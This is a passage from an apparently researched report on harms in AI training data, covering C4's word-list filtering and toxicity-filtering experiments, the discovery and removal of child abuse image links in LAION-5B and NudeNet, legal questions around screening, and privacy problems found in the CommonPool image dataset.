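Google trained both T5 and the Switch Transformer on C4, and at the time of the audit these were two of the largest English language models. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) also lists C4 among the sources for Google's LaMDA and Meta's first LLaMA. Its table is only a rough guide, since it also lists C4 as a source for two other models that are older than the dataset.

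The list also affected how T5 divides text into pieces. The pieces come from a fixed vocabulary, and Google built the English part of it from the cleaned C4, where the blocked words do not occur. T5 therefore has no piece for "sex" and splits the word into "s" and "ex". Developers who adapt T5 to a new task normally keep its vocabulary, so they inherit this gap too.

It is harder to say which later datasets copied the rule. Mendu, Yenala and colleagues write in *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) that FineWeb, a popular dataset from Hugging Face, filters with the same word list, while Arnett and colleagues describe it as filtering by web address. Outsiders cannot check this for many commercial models. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and found no description of harm filtering for ten models or model families, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3. They also found that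 newer reports tended to disclose less than those from the years just after C4.

Dodge and colleagues recommended that dataset builders stop using word lists, and their version of C4 without the word-list filter has been available since 2021. Developers who download it can avoid this one mistake in their next model, but that doesn't change T5 or the models already built from it.

### What removal does to a model's output

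Deleting toxic text makes a model produce less of it. Longpre and colleagues trained a series of models with 1.5 billion parameters, small by current standards, on differently filtered versions of C4 and another large dataset, the Pile. For C4, they started from a version that had not been filtered with the word list. They removed pages that Perspective scored above various thresholds, and in one case applied C4's word list instead. They then measured how often each model wrote toxic text when prompted, how well it recognised toxic text after further training, and how well it answered questions on ordinary subjects. The figures are changes relative to the model trained on unfiltered C4.

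| Filter | Text kept | Toxic output | Recognising toxic text | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective above 0.9 | 95% | −9% | −0.9% | −0.7% |
| Perspective above 0.7 | 86% | −24% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
| Perspective above 0.5 | 76% | −35% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| Perspective above 0.3 | 61% | −52% | −5.2% | −2.7% |
| C4's word list | 79% | −26% | −1.8% | – |
| *Least* toxic pages removed | 92% | +16% | +1.4% | +1.7% |

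The word list reduced toxic output about as much as the classifier did at a threshold of 0.7, but deleted about 50% more text. The comparison favours the classifier somewhat, because Perspective also graded the outputs. Still, *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* reached a similar result in 2021 with a filter that did not rely on Perspective. Models trained on the text that filter kept had lower maximum toxicity than models trained on text filtered with a blocklist.

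The loss in question answering might come from having less text to learn from, as Longpre and colleagues acknowledged. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) separates the effect of having less text from the effect of removing toxic text, using small models and a small corpus in which 3.39% of sentences were toxic or hateful. Dropping those sentences significantly reduced the models' stereotyped bias and slightly harmed their performance. Dropping the same number of harmless sentences harmed performance just as much but did not reduce bias to the same degree. In that experiment, performance fell because the corpus was smaller, while removing toxic text reduced bias. It is unknown whether the same holds for a model thousands of times larger.

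Much heavier filtering more clearly weakens a model. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained DeepMind models with 1.4 billion parameters on C4 after filtering it again with Perspective. Their strictest version kept only 22% of the documents. They had each model continue harmless prompts, 25 times per prompt. At least one continuation was toxic for 44% of prompts with the ordinary model and 17% with the strictly filtered one. But the filtered model predicted text about as poorly as a model a third of its size. Screening the ordinary model's outputs with a separate classifier lowered the figure to 5% without removing anything from the training data.

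The strictly filtered model's predictions also deteriorated more on text about women than about men, more on text about minority ethnic groups than about European Americans, and more on tweets in African American English than in White-aligned English. When human raters looked at outputs that Perspective still scored as highly toxic after strong filtering, they judged most of them harmless. The word "gay" appeared in 30% of the strictly filtered model's outputs that scored above 0.5.

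Filtering for quality does not replace filtering for toxicity. When Longpre and colleagues removed the pages of C4 that looked least like books and Wikipedia, models trained on the rest answered questions better but produced 7% to 11% more toxic text. Stranisci and Hardmeier found that a filter of this kind kept about 85% of all sentences and about 90% of the harmful ones. DCLM-Edu's filter, which the Swiss developers relied on, rates educational value instead and may work better, but these results are a reason to check whether it does.

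### Pages about harm and pages meant to harm

Mendu and colleagues at Microsoft divided web pages into three groups: pages unrelated to any harm, "topical" pages that discuss a harmful subject neutrally or helpfully, such as advice on preventing suicide, and "toxic" pages that promote or carry out the harm. The five kinds of harm were hate and violence, ideological harm such as misinformation, sexual content, illegal activity and self-harm. They had GPT-4 Omni, an OpenAI model, classify a million pages from each of Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb.

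They found that 6.8% of C4 pages were topical and 2.1% were toxic. The ratio depends heavily on the subject. For hate and violence, C4 had about nine topical pages for every toxic one, so a filter based on subject alone would mostly delete news, history and advocacy against hate. For sexual content, unfiltered Common Crawl had more than four toxic pages for every topical one.

Toxic sexual pages made up 2.2% of Common Crawl and 0.5% of C4, while toxic pages about hate and violence made up 0.2% of Common Crawl and 0.3% of C4. One would expect this pattern from a word list dominated by sexual terms, though C4's other rules and differences between the crawls may explain some of the change.

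These percentages are least reliable for hate. Two experts labelled 491 pages to test the classifier. About 27% of the pages it flagged as toxic for hate and violence were not toxic, and it missed 39% of the pages that were. Many of the mistakes involved pages that reported a hateful statement without endorsing it. The team also trained a much smaller classifier, small enough to run on a whole dataset, but it missed more than half of the hateful pages that GPT-4 Omni had identified. This work doesn't yet give maintainers a dependable way to remove toxic pages about hate while keeping topical ones. The team didn't train a model on the filtered data, so the benefit of separating the two is expected but untested.

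### Toxic text as training material

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, argue that a developer who plans to correct a model after pretraining may want some toxic text in the corpus. Their explanation starts from the idea that a model represents concepts as directions in its internal activity. It has more concepts than independent directions, so some must overlap. The researchers define the entanglement of concept *i* as

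E(*i*) = max |*v*(*i*) · *v*(*j*)|, over every other concept *j*

where each *v* is a direction of length one. If the direction for toxicity lies at 60 degrees to the direction for medicine, their product is 0.5, and pushing the model one step away from toxicity also pushes it half a step along the direction for medicine. In a toy model, the researchers found that a rare concept became less entangled as they added more examples of it. They reasoned that a model which has seen little abuse has no distinct direction for it, which makes abuse harder to suppress without damaging something else.

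To test this on language, they trained models with a billion parameters on C4, which they treated as clean text, and added posts from the forum 4chan. The posts made up as much as 25% of the data, while the amount of C4 stayed constant. They then tried three ways of making the models less toxic: steering, which shifts a model's internal activity away from the toxic direction while it writes; fine-tuning on good examples; and preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. They used Perspective to score the outputs from 0 to 100.

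| Correction after pretraining | Toxicity with no 4chan | Toxicity with 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Fine-tuning on good examples | 39.3 | 37.6 |

Weak steering barely affected how well either model predicted ordinary text. Stronger steering brought toxicity down to 2.6 in the 4chan model but considerably damaged its ability to predict ordinary text. The benefit peaked at around 10% and then shrank. Attempts to trick the 4chan model into harmful answers succeeded 38.5% of the time under strong steering, compared with 46% for the clean model.

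Li and colleagues tested models of one size, trained on about 20 billion tokens, which is too little evidence for what they call a definitive answer on whether to filter toxic data. The gain from fine-tuning, one of the most common corrections, was less than two points. The experiment also added abusive text to a dataset that had already lost its obscene pages, so it does not show what effect C4's own deleted pages would have had. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* does not contradict the experiment, because it measured stereotyped bias in models that had not been steered.

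### Removal and who it silences

The case for removal is that a model imitates its training text, and a maintainer cannot know who will use the result. The first row of Li and colleagues' table shows what happens when someone runs a downloaded model without any correction: the model trained on 4chan is the worse one. Longpre and colleagues' results suggest that a lenient filter does little harm to a model's other abilities. Deleting 5% of the text reduced toxic output by 9% and lowered scores on the other tests by less than 1%. People targeted by abuse also benefit from seeing less of it. Welbl and colleagues' strictest filter lowered the average toxicity of continuations of tweets in African American English from 0.11 to 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, as judged by human raters, though with only 100 samples for each model.

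The opposing argument is that filters also remove ordinary writing by and about the groups most often targeted by abuse. Abusive text often names the group it attacks, so a classifier trained on abuse learns to treat the group's name as a sign of abuse. A word list has a similar problem with slurs, which members of a group may use among themselves without offence. Dodge and colleagues predicted that models would work worse for these groups as a result, for example in translation or search. Welbl and colleagues confirmed part of this by measuring how well models predicted text by and about these groups, but did not test finished products.

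The evidence for this second argument is strong for dialect, fairly strong for sexual orientation, and weaker for women. It also concerns particular filters more than removal in general. C4's list deleted a whole page if it contained a single listed word, and Welbl and colleagues' strictest filter deleted 78% of a dataset that was already clean by most standards. A lenient classifier does much less damage, although it leaves more abuse behind and can still be biased in what it removes. Because the choice of tool and threshold matters a good deal, a maintainer should measure what each option removes, by dialect and by group, before publishing the dataset.

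Even a careful maintainer cannot choose one threshold that suits everyone. Developers of a children's reading app may want the strictest setting in Longpre and colleagues' table. Developers of an abuse detector would want to remove the *least* toxic pages instead, since the model trained without those pages recognised toxic text best. Maintainers can avoid some of this conflict by labelling toxic pages, or by rewriting them as *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) proposes. They can also publish the dataset with and without the filter, as Dodge and colleagues did for C4, but this means storing a second copy. The version of C4 without the word list takes up 380 gigabytes compressed.

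## LAION-5B: illegal images found after release

A maintainer cannot offer developers an unfiltered version of a dataset alongside the filtered one if it contains child sexual abuse material (CSAM), because almost nobody may lawfully keep such images. In 2022 LAION, a small German nonprofit, released LAION-5B, a dataset of 5.85 billion links to captioned images. LAION withdrew it in December 2023, after a Stanford researcher found links to CSAM that LAION's filters had missed. It published a cleaned version eight months later.

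### Filters and early warnings

Each entry in LAION-5B lists a picture's web address, caption and dimensions, along with a few predictions about the picture. The addresses and captions come from Common Crawl. The dataset doesn't include the pictures, so developers download them themselves. Stability AI funded the dataset's development and used parts of it to train versions of its image generator, Stable Diffusion.

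To find captions that matched their pictures, LAION used CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns a picture or a text into a list of numbers. For a picture *u* and a caption *v*, LAION computed the cosine similarity

sim(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|)

which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. According to *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025), this step discarded about 90% of the pairs. It tested only whether a caption fitted, so an illegal picture with an accurate caption would pass.

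LAION tried to remove illegal pictures. A classifier scored how likely each picture was to be sexually explicit, and a filter compared pictures with a set of keywords. But most explicit pictures stayed in the dataset with their scores attached, which left developers to exclude them.

Several people had raised concerns before the Stanford report. *Multimodal datasets* (2021), an audit of the smaller LAION-400M, found serious faults in how LAION had released it. The same year, LAION's lead engineer, Richard Vencu, wrote on the group's public chat server that the team had tried to remove illegal images "but there's no guarantee all of them are out". 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed* (2023) quotes this message and describes an August 2022 report to Hugging Face, which hosted a copy of LAION-5B. The report concerned an entry whose caption suggested child abuse. Seven months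 later, one of the dataset's engineers answered that the link was dead and they had removed the entry anyway.

Reviewers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, raised severe ethical concerns about the paper describing LAION-5B. As Gupta (2024) recounts in *LAION and the Challenges of Preventing AI-Generated CSAM*, the ethics reviewers recommended accepting the paper because the work would circulate anyway. The conference then gave the paper a best paper award.

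### How Stanford counted images it could not view

David Thiel, chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, began checking LAION-5B in September 2023. Someone outside Stanford had told his team about suspicious entries and had been unable to get anyone to act on them. US law did not allow the team to view the images, so Thiel relied on organisations and services that could check them. He describes this method in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) and in an interview, *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (Hendrix, 2023).

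The team began with entries that LAION's own classifier had scored as most explicit and sent their addresses to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that fetches each picture and checks it against known abuse images. PhotoDNA uses perceptual hashes, which still match after someone resizes a picture. Staff at the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P), who may lawfully view such images, then examined the matches and discarded any false ones. The team searched for other entries that resembled the confirmed ones and sent those to PhotoDNA too. To find illegal pictures not yet on any list, the team used a classifier from Thorn, a US child-safety nonprofit, and passed the highest-scoring addresses to C3P.

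PhotoDNA accepted about five addresses a second, so checking all 5.85 billion would have taken 37 years. The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023) reports that the team examined more than 32 million entries, or about half of one percent. The team found 3,226 suspected items, and outside organisations validated 1,008 of them.

The true number was probably higher. About 30% of the links the team tried were dead, and some of the images they pointed to may have been online when developers trained their models. Thiel guessed that the dataset contained two to five times as many illegal images as he had found. Even at five times as many, only about one entry in 360,000 would be illegal, so a maintainer who inspected 10,000 random entries would have less than a 3% chance of finding one.

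### LAION's complaint about late disclosure

LAION took its datasets offline on 19 December 2023, the day before Stanford published the report. It urged people with copies to delete them or remove the suspected links. In its statement that day, LAION (2023) described the withdrawal as temporary. After speaking with Hamburg's data protection commissioner, it added that European privacy law required the illegal data to be deleted immediately.

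When it released the cleaned dataset, LAION (2024) also objected that it had learned of the report from Bloomberg one day before publication, although Stanford had known about the problem for weeks or even months. Researchers who find a security flaw in software normally tell its maintainers privately and give them time to fix it. Gizmodo reported that LAION acted after receiving an advance copy of the report, but this doesn't suggest that LAION had much more than a day's notice.

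The complaint seems fair, because LAION could have withdrawn the dataset earlier if Stanford had warned it privately, which Stanford could have done without sending any illegal links. Stanford did report the addresses to C3P and to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearinghouse for such reports. Those reports could help get the images taken down, but LAION-5B remained available for download in the meantime.

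LAION had missed other chances to act. Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) notes that developers had been flagging at least some of the images in online forums since April 2023. Together with the seven-month wait at Hugging Face, this suggests that ordinary users had no dependable way to get a report investigated promptly.

### Cleaning the dataset without looking at it

Thiel first hoped to delete the illegal links and leave the rest of the dataset online. But sites that host datasets usually keep a record of changes, so anyone could have compared the old version with the new one and found the addresses of the abuse images. By the time he published, he thought that nobody should offer the LAION datasets for download, although researchers might keep some copies.

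*Multimodal datasets* had argued against retracting LAION-400M, especially because researchers find it hard to get access to such data. LAION shared that view, and its solution to the problem of the change record was to delete many harmless links along with the illegal ones. It published the result, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024. The repair had five steps:

1. LAION started with hashes of the original pictures, which it had computed in early 2023 so that developers could tell if someone had replaced the picture behind a link.
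2. Child-protection organisations gave LAION 16.2 million hashes of known or suspected abuse images and their addresses. Thiel supplied a further 3,114 from his investigation.
3. LAION compared the hashes by computer and deleted all 2,236 entries that matched. Nobody had to open a link or look at a picture.
4. LAION also deleted entries that its classifier had scored above 0.95 for explicit content and whose text triggered a keyword filter. Child-protection organisations had recommended the keywords. LAION gives the total removed as about 65 million entries, or 1.1% of the dataset.
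5. Anyone who still has the old dataset can compare it with the new one and delete everything that is missing from the new version, without learning which links were illegal.

Only about one in 29,000 of the deleted entries had matched a list of abuse images. Deleting harmless entries is normally a drawback of filtering, but here it hides which links were illegal. LAION also made a stricter version by deleting about 176 million entries, which removed most of the explicit pictures. Researchers must give their affiliation and agree to conditions before they can download either version.

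The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that finds abuse images and gets them taken down, supplied one of the hash lists. The lists differed greatly in how useful they were:

| Source of hashes | Number supplied | Matches in LAION-5B |
|---|---|---|
| C3P | 14 million | 1,129 |
| IWF | 2.2 million | 18 |
| Thiel | 3,114 | 1,714 |

The matches add up to 2,861, but LAION gives a total of 2,236, presumably because the lists overlapped. If so, C3P and the IWF account for at most 1,147 matches. At least 1,089, or nearly half, came only from Thiel's list, which he compiled by searching LAION-5B itself. A maintainer with only the two large lists would have missed those links.

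LAION probably missed known abuse images partly because it used exact hashes, which would miss a resized copy that PhotoDNA's perceptual hashes might catch. Thiel told Hendrix that LAION could have filtered out every known abuse image while building the dataset if it had consulted a child-safety organisation. Catching them all would have required perceptual hashes as well as exact ones.

LAION calls 2,236 a "strict upper bound" on the dataset's links to abuse images known to its partners. It suggests that about 1,200 of these links were dead, because Stanford had confirmed only 1,008 live ones. Many probably were dead, but Stanford had tested only a small part of the dataset, so some may have been live links that it never tried. The upper bound excludes altered copies and images that no one had yet reported.

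Other researchers have since built on the cleaned dataset, including those who made Re-LAION-Caption 19M in 2025. LAION's repair does not correct other datasets drawn from the same web pages. One such dataset, CommonPool, overlaps substantially with LAION-5B, according to *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*.

### Why few developers could do this alone

A developer repeating the work would first need hashes of billions of pictures. LAION already had these, but a developer starting from a list of links would have to download the pictures, including any illegal ones. The developer would also need lists of known illegal images, which child-protection bodies generally share with partners but do not publish. Someone with the legal authority to view the images would then have to check doubtful matches.

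Very few people have the legal authority to handle child sexual abuse images. 404 Media reported that the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) may download, view and hold them under an agreement with the Crown Prosecution Service, which prosecutes most crimes in England and Wales. At Purdue University in Indiana, local law enforcement has deputised two researchers, who must do such work inside a secure police facility. LAION was already working with the IWF when the Stanford report came out, but still needed eight months to release a cleaned version of the dataset.

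LAION recommended a larger joint effort to give dataset builders access to hash lists. The IWF now offers *Image Intercept*, a hash-matching tool for small businesses, but it is meant to protect online platforms, which have far fewer images to check than LAION-5B has links.

Even a large company can screen training data badly. In 2025, Amazon scanned public web data before training its models, removed 1,098,047 items of suspected CSAM, and reported them all to NCMEC. In a letter to the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, Amazon (2026) wrote that human reviewers later confirmed only 4,376 as CSAM, which makes the other 99.6% false positives.

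Hash matching usually flags few harmless pictures, but a perceptual hash needs a threshold for how similar two fingerprints must be to count as a match. Suppose a company scans 5 billion pictures, of which 5,000 are illegal, and detects every illegal one. If one harmless picture in 100 million matches by accident, the company will also flag 50 harmless pictures. If a looser threshold raises that rate to one in 5,000, it will flag a million harmless pictures, and only about 0.5% of all flagged pictures will be illegal.

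An Amazon spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had chosen an "over-inclusive threshold". This may be sensible for removing pictures from a training dataset, since losing a million harmless pictures out of billions does little harm, but it is a poor way to decide what to report to the authorities. The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), which carries the Bloomberg story, quotes an NCMEC official who called the reports "inactionable" because they gave almost no information about where the images had come from. Google and OpenAI also found and reported suspected material in their training data. The official said that companies other than Amazon sent very few reports, but with enough detail for NCMEC to pass them to the police.

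Amazon has since withdrawn the false reports and given NCMEC the addresses it had for the confirmed images. It says additional filters have substantially reduced its false positive rate.

### Models trained before the repair

Re-LAION-5B did not change the models already trained on the old dataset, and Thiel thought those models caused most of the harm. He was especially concerned about Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open-weight model that anyone can download and modify. By the end of 2023, it probably had thousands of variants, many of them trained further to produce explicit images.

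Runway, the New York company that had released the model, removed it from Hugging Face on 29 August 2024, the day before LAION published the cleaned dataset. Runway called this a "planned deprecation" of models it no longer maintained. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that David Evan Harris, a researcher at Berkeley, had recently asked the company why the model was still available. Thiel praised LAION's cleanup and said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models" that could still produce abuse images.

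In a case study for the Partnership on AI (November 2024), Thorn wrote that variants of Stable Diffusion 1.5 were still the most popular way to generate abuse images in dark-web communities. IWF analysts found more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, though this count covers images from any model.

It is unclear how much the illegal training images helped Stable Diffusion make new ones. A model that has learned from explicit pictures of adults and ordinary pictures of children can combine the two. Thiel's report says that the illegal images probably still had some influence, particularly where the same picture of a victim appeared repeatedly. Removing those images matters for the victims even if the model can still generate abuse images. But to prevent that, a maintainer would probably have to remove far more, such as all explicit pictures or all pictures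 of children. Thiel suggested both as possible ways to rebuild the dataset.

Stability AI responded to the Stanford report by pointing out that Runway had released Stable Diffusion 1.5, and said that its own models had used a filtered part of LAION-5B. Developers of image models now disclose less about their training data. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) suggests that the scrutiny of LAION may be one reason, and gives the example of Stable Diffusion 3.5-Large, whose documentation mentions only synthetic data and "filtered publicly available data". Thiel could audit LAION-5B because it was public, and he suspected that private datasets had the same problem to varying degrees.

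### NudeNet and the persistence of withdrawn datasets

NudeNet raised a more direct legal problem because it contains the pictures themselves, more than 700,000 of them, so everyone who downloaded the full dataset received the illegal ones. Researchers use it to train programs that detect nudity, including content moderation tools. Its pictures came from social media, image hosts and pornography sites, and it had been available through the file-sharing site Academic Torrents since June 2019.

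In 2025, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P) found nearly 680 images in the NudeNet dataset, about one in 1,000, that it knew or suspected to be abusive or otherwise harmful images of minors. More than 120 showed known or identified victims. C3P did not search for abuse images it did not already know about. Its *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* also counts more than 250 academic works that cited or used NudeNet, or used a classifier trained on it. Of 50 works that C3P checked, 13 used the images and 29 used the classifier. Academic Torrents removed the flagged images after C3P sent a notice, but this did not affect classifiers that researchers had already downloaded.

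C3P investigated after a report from Mark Russo, an app developer who had unknowingly stored the illegal images in his Google Drive. Google had suspended his accounts, and he was locked out of them for months, according to 404 Media's *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data*. 404 Media knew of no other user who had reported the dataset, NudeNet, to child-safety organisations. Russo's experience gives other developers a reason to delete a suspicious dataset without reporting it, which would leave everyone else's copies untouched.

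Withdrawn datasets can remain in use for years. *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) examined nearly 1,000 papers that cited three datasets of faces or people. The makers of two of them, MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC, had withdrawn their data in April 2019 after criticism over privacy. MS-Celeb-1M was Microsoft's face recognition dataset, and DukeMTMC contained video recorded on Duke University's campus.

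Peng and colleagues sampled about a fifth of the relevant papers and found that those published in 2020 had used MS-Celeb-1M or its derivatives 54 times and DukeMTMC or its derivatives 73 times. If the sample was typical, the full numbers would be around 270 and 365. MS-Celeb-1M was still on Academic Torrents and the Internet Archive. The researchers could not find the original DukeMTMC, but two derivative datasets still contained its images. They also found 20 online code repositories with models trained on MS-Celeb-1M.

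Some of these researchers may not have known there was an ethical problem. Microsoft told a journalist that it had removed the dataset because "the research challenge is over". One of DukeMTMC's creators apologised publicly, but not through the dataset's official channels. Peng and colleagues had counted, in an earlier blog post, at least 135 papers that used DukeMTMC data after its withdrawal, many of them at leading conferences.

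Use of a dataset may eventually decline. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found only four online projects using MS-Celeb-1M in December 2022, compared with 21 in an earlier count. But the researchers found none through the code-hosting site's own search and had to use Google, so they may have missed some.

LAION handled its withdrawal better than the makers of those two datasets. It said publicly what was wrong, urged people to stop using the old version, and gave them a safe way to clean their copies. Links in old copies stop working over time, but pictures that developers have already downloaded remain, and LAION cannot make anyone clean their copies.

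### The legal risk of looking

Under US federal law, viewing, searching for or possessing CSAM can be a crime. Online platforms must report apparent CSAM when they become aware of it, but no federal law requires them to look for it. It is unclear how the law treats a list of links, or someone who has unknowingly stored a thousand illegal images among billions. Developers who screen a dataset may discover that they hold illegal files, and could then no longer say they didn't know.

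In July 2025, Senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim introduced the PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025, a bill to encourage screening. It would require the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish, within a year of enactment, a voluntary framework for finding, removing and reporting CSAM in datasets built with automated crawlers or scrapers. Courts would have to dismiss claims over this work against anyone covered by the bill who followed the framework, except in cases of intentional misconduct, recklessness or gross negligence.

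The bill's protection would cover AI developers and "data collectors", which it defines as anyone who specialises in collecting, cleaning and organising large amounts of data to train AI. LAION would probably qualify, although it mainly publishes datasets, and Common Crawl might too. The bill gives less help to outsiders like Thiel who audit someone else's dataset, since they may be neither developers nor data collectors. It also does not settle whether links alone count as CSAM.

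The bill may not protect companies from criminal prosecution, because it bars any "cause of action", a term that lawyers mostly use for civil claims. But the Office of Senator John Cornyn (2025) says that companies following the framework in good faith would not be "legally punished" for accidentally handling CSAM. If developers avoid looking for CSAM because of criminal liability, Congress may need to say explicitly that the bill covers it.

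The announcement also repeated a misleading statistic, citing nearly half a million AI-related reports to NCMEC in the first half of 2025 as evidence that AI-generated material was spreading. As Pfefferkorn explains in her *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, about 380,000 of the 485,000 reports came from Amazon's scanning of its training data, and none of Amazon's reports involved AI-generated images. NCMEC's form had one "Generative AI" checkbox for both AI-generated images and images found in training data. The figure therefore reflected Amazon's data screening, which the bill would encourage, more than the spread of AI-generated images.

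The bill has not become law. Legilist, a site that tracks legislation, lists no action since 22 July 2025, when the Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee. In August 2026, the committee advanced several other measures on children's online safety, but not this one. The bill will expire if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

The UK agreement that lets the Internet Watch Foundation handle child sexual abuse images does not cover dataset maintainers.

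Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has prohibited providers from offering AI systems specifically intended to generate CSAM. INHOPE's *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026) explains that the ban also covers systems that lack adequate safeguards if they can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material without significant technical changes. National law can still permit authorised testing. The ban could affect a company that offers a model like Stable Diffusion 1.5 in the EU, but it does not require maintainers to screen their datasets.

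In June 2026, EU negotiators provisionally agreed to update the bloc's criminal law on child sexual abuse, but the directive still needs formal adoption. A temporary EU rule allows online service providers to voluntarily detect, report and remove CSAM until 3 April 2028. A nonprofit that compiles lists of image links might not count as a service provider under that rule.

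## CommonPool: personal data in an image dataset

CommonPool is a public collection of links to 12.8 billion captioned images, more than twice as many as LAION-5B. Researchers released it in April 2023 for DataComp, a contest in selecting training data for image models. DCLM later adapted the contest to text. The researchers filtered out pictures and captions that their software flagged as sexually explicit, and they took steps to hide people's faces. Two years later, an audit of one thousandth of the collection still found passports, credit cards and hundreds of résumés.

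### What the makers did about privacy

Like LAION's datasets, CommonPool was published as a table of links and captions taken from Common Crawl, without the pictures. It came with a script that downloads the pictures from their original sites.

CommonPool's makers warned in its documentation that "it is highly likely that there is sensitive data in the dataset". Their main protection was face blurring. They ran a free face detector, SCRFD, on the images and published the position of every face it found. The download script blurs those areas unless the user turns blurring off. In their tests, models trained on blurred images did about as well as models trained on unblurred ones. But anyone who wants a collection of faces can use the published positions to cut them out.

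Hugging Face, which hosts the table, also connects it to a tool from the company Spawning AI that lets people search for their own information and remove it. The tool helps only those who already suspect that they are in the dataset. The makers meant CommonPool for academic research, but its licence allows commercial use, and by 2025 Hugging Face had counted 2.2 million downloads of the DataComp datasets.

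### What the auditors found

Rachel Hong of the University of Washington and five colleagues downloaded the smallest version of CommonPool in April 2025 for *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*. That version has 12.8 million randomly chosen entries, or 0.1% of the whole. They used software to read text in the pictures, then ran Presidio, a Microsoft tool that detects personal details, over that text and the captions. Presidio often wrongly flagged random strings of digits as identity numbers, so the researchers checked the flagged pictures by eye before counting anything.

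Researchers found images in CommonPool of credit cards with names and security codes, driving licences, passports, US social security numbers and birth certificates, some of them children's. They gave examples but no total. One picture showed an unconscious child in a hospital bed, and its caption gave the child's full name and medical condition.

The auditors counted résumés more carefully. A keyword search found 3,770 entries, of which 3,634 could still be downloaded. After discarding illegible documents and obvious fakes, they had 805 résumés and cover letters. They then looked for each applicant online and accepted a match only if a public profile or news story shared the name and at least three other details, such as a job title or graduation year. This left 168. Of these, 112 gave a physical address, and some mentioned a disability, a criminal record or the birth dates of the applicant's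 children.

The sample was a random thousandth of the dataset, so the 168 confirmed résumés correspond to about 168,000 in the full dataset. The typical chance error in a count of *k* rare items is about √*k*, or 13 here. The auditors were making several estimates at once, so they allowed a wider margin of about 32 and reported a range of 136,000 to 200,000. The true number is probably higher, because the search used English keywords and many of the 637 unmatched applicants may be real people without a public profile. Counting all 805 would give about 800,000.

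To test the blurring, the auditors ran Rekognition, a commercial face detector from Amazon, on 100,000 random pictures. In 1,445 of them it reported a face where SCRFD had found none. The auditors checked these by eye and found that 854 showed real people, while the rest were drawings or mistakes. Scaled up to 12.8 billion, that is

12.8 billion × 854 / 100,000 ≈ 109 million

pictures with unblurred faces, with a range of 100 to 119 million. Most of the faces were smaller than 20 by 20 pixels, so many would be hard to recognise on their own. However, 52 of the 854 pictures came with a name, and 48 clearly showed a child under 13. By the same arithmetic, those 48 would stand for about 6 million pictures of young children.

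Blurring also doesn't remove captions that name the person, or the hidden data that cameras attach to photographs. CommonPool's download tool saves this data along with each picture. About 102,000 pictures in the sample had a location field. The auditors examined 5,000 of these and found exact coordinates in 28.6%. The makers could easily remove the location data, because a program can do it without anyone judging what a picture shows.

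### Why there is no list to match against

LAION could remove known abuse images because child-protection organisations had digital fingerprints of them. No similar list exists for private pictures, and compiling one would mean collecting the information that people do not want shared.

Even with such a list, a maintainer would have to decide what counts as private. The auditors found 22 entries that linked a named person to being gay, lesbian or otherwise LGBTQ+, eight of them from news sites. One showed a high school student at a queer event. The student had given an interview and supplied the photograph, so publishing the article was not wrong, but agreeing to appear in a news story is different from agreeing to have the photograph used to train an image model. Similarly, Fortune (2024) reported that LAION-5B included pictures of children taken from parents' blogs and little-watched YouTube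 videos, which the families had probably meant for relatives and friends.

European regulators also treat privacy as a matter of context. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, adopted its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* in July 2026 and held a public consultation on them until 30 October. Under the draft, what people could reasonably expect depends on who published the information, what kind of site it was on, whether the site tried to keep out crawlers, and whether the person is a child or a public figure. A filter that processes only a picture and its caption can determine few of these things.

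### Redaction by pattern and by precedent

Maintainers of text datasets usually redact personal data that matches fixed patterns, as in Dolma. FineWeb masks email and IP addresses this way, and the EDPB draft recommends such filters for details like social security numbers. The filters need little compute, and a maintainer can say exactly what they remove, but they don't account for context.

Henderson, Krass and colleagues (2022), in *Pile of Law*, proposed learning from courts how to make the harder decisions, because courts have long had to publish documents about people without exposing them unnecessarily. They collected about 256 gigabytes of English-language legal and administrative text from 35 sources and compared the privacy rules behind it with those of other countries. Some rules hold almost everywhere, and courts generally hide the names of minors, dates of birth and account numbers.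 US federal courts remove birth dates even if they are already public elsewhere. Other rules differ because countries have different values. US courts normally name the people in a civil case, while German judgments omit all identifying information.

The more ambitious part of the proposal concerns cases in which a court has a choice. The US Board of Immigration Appeals prints some applicants' full names and reduces others to initials. Henderson and colleagues masked the words that referred to the applicant and trained a small language model to predict from each paragraph which the board had done. The model's F1 score was about 80%. F1 combines precision *P*, the share of predicted pseudonyms that were right, with recall *R*, the share of actual pseudonyms that the model found:

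F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

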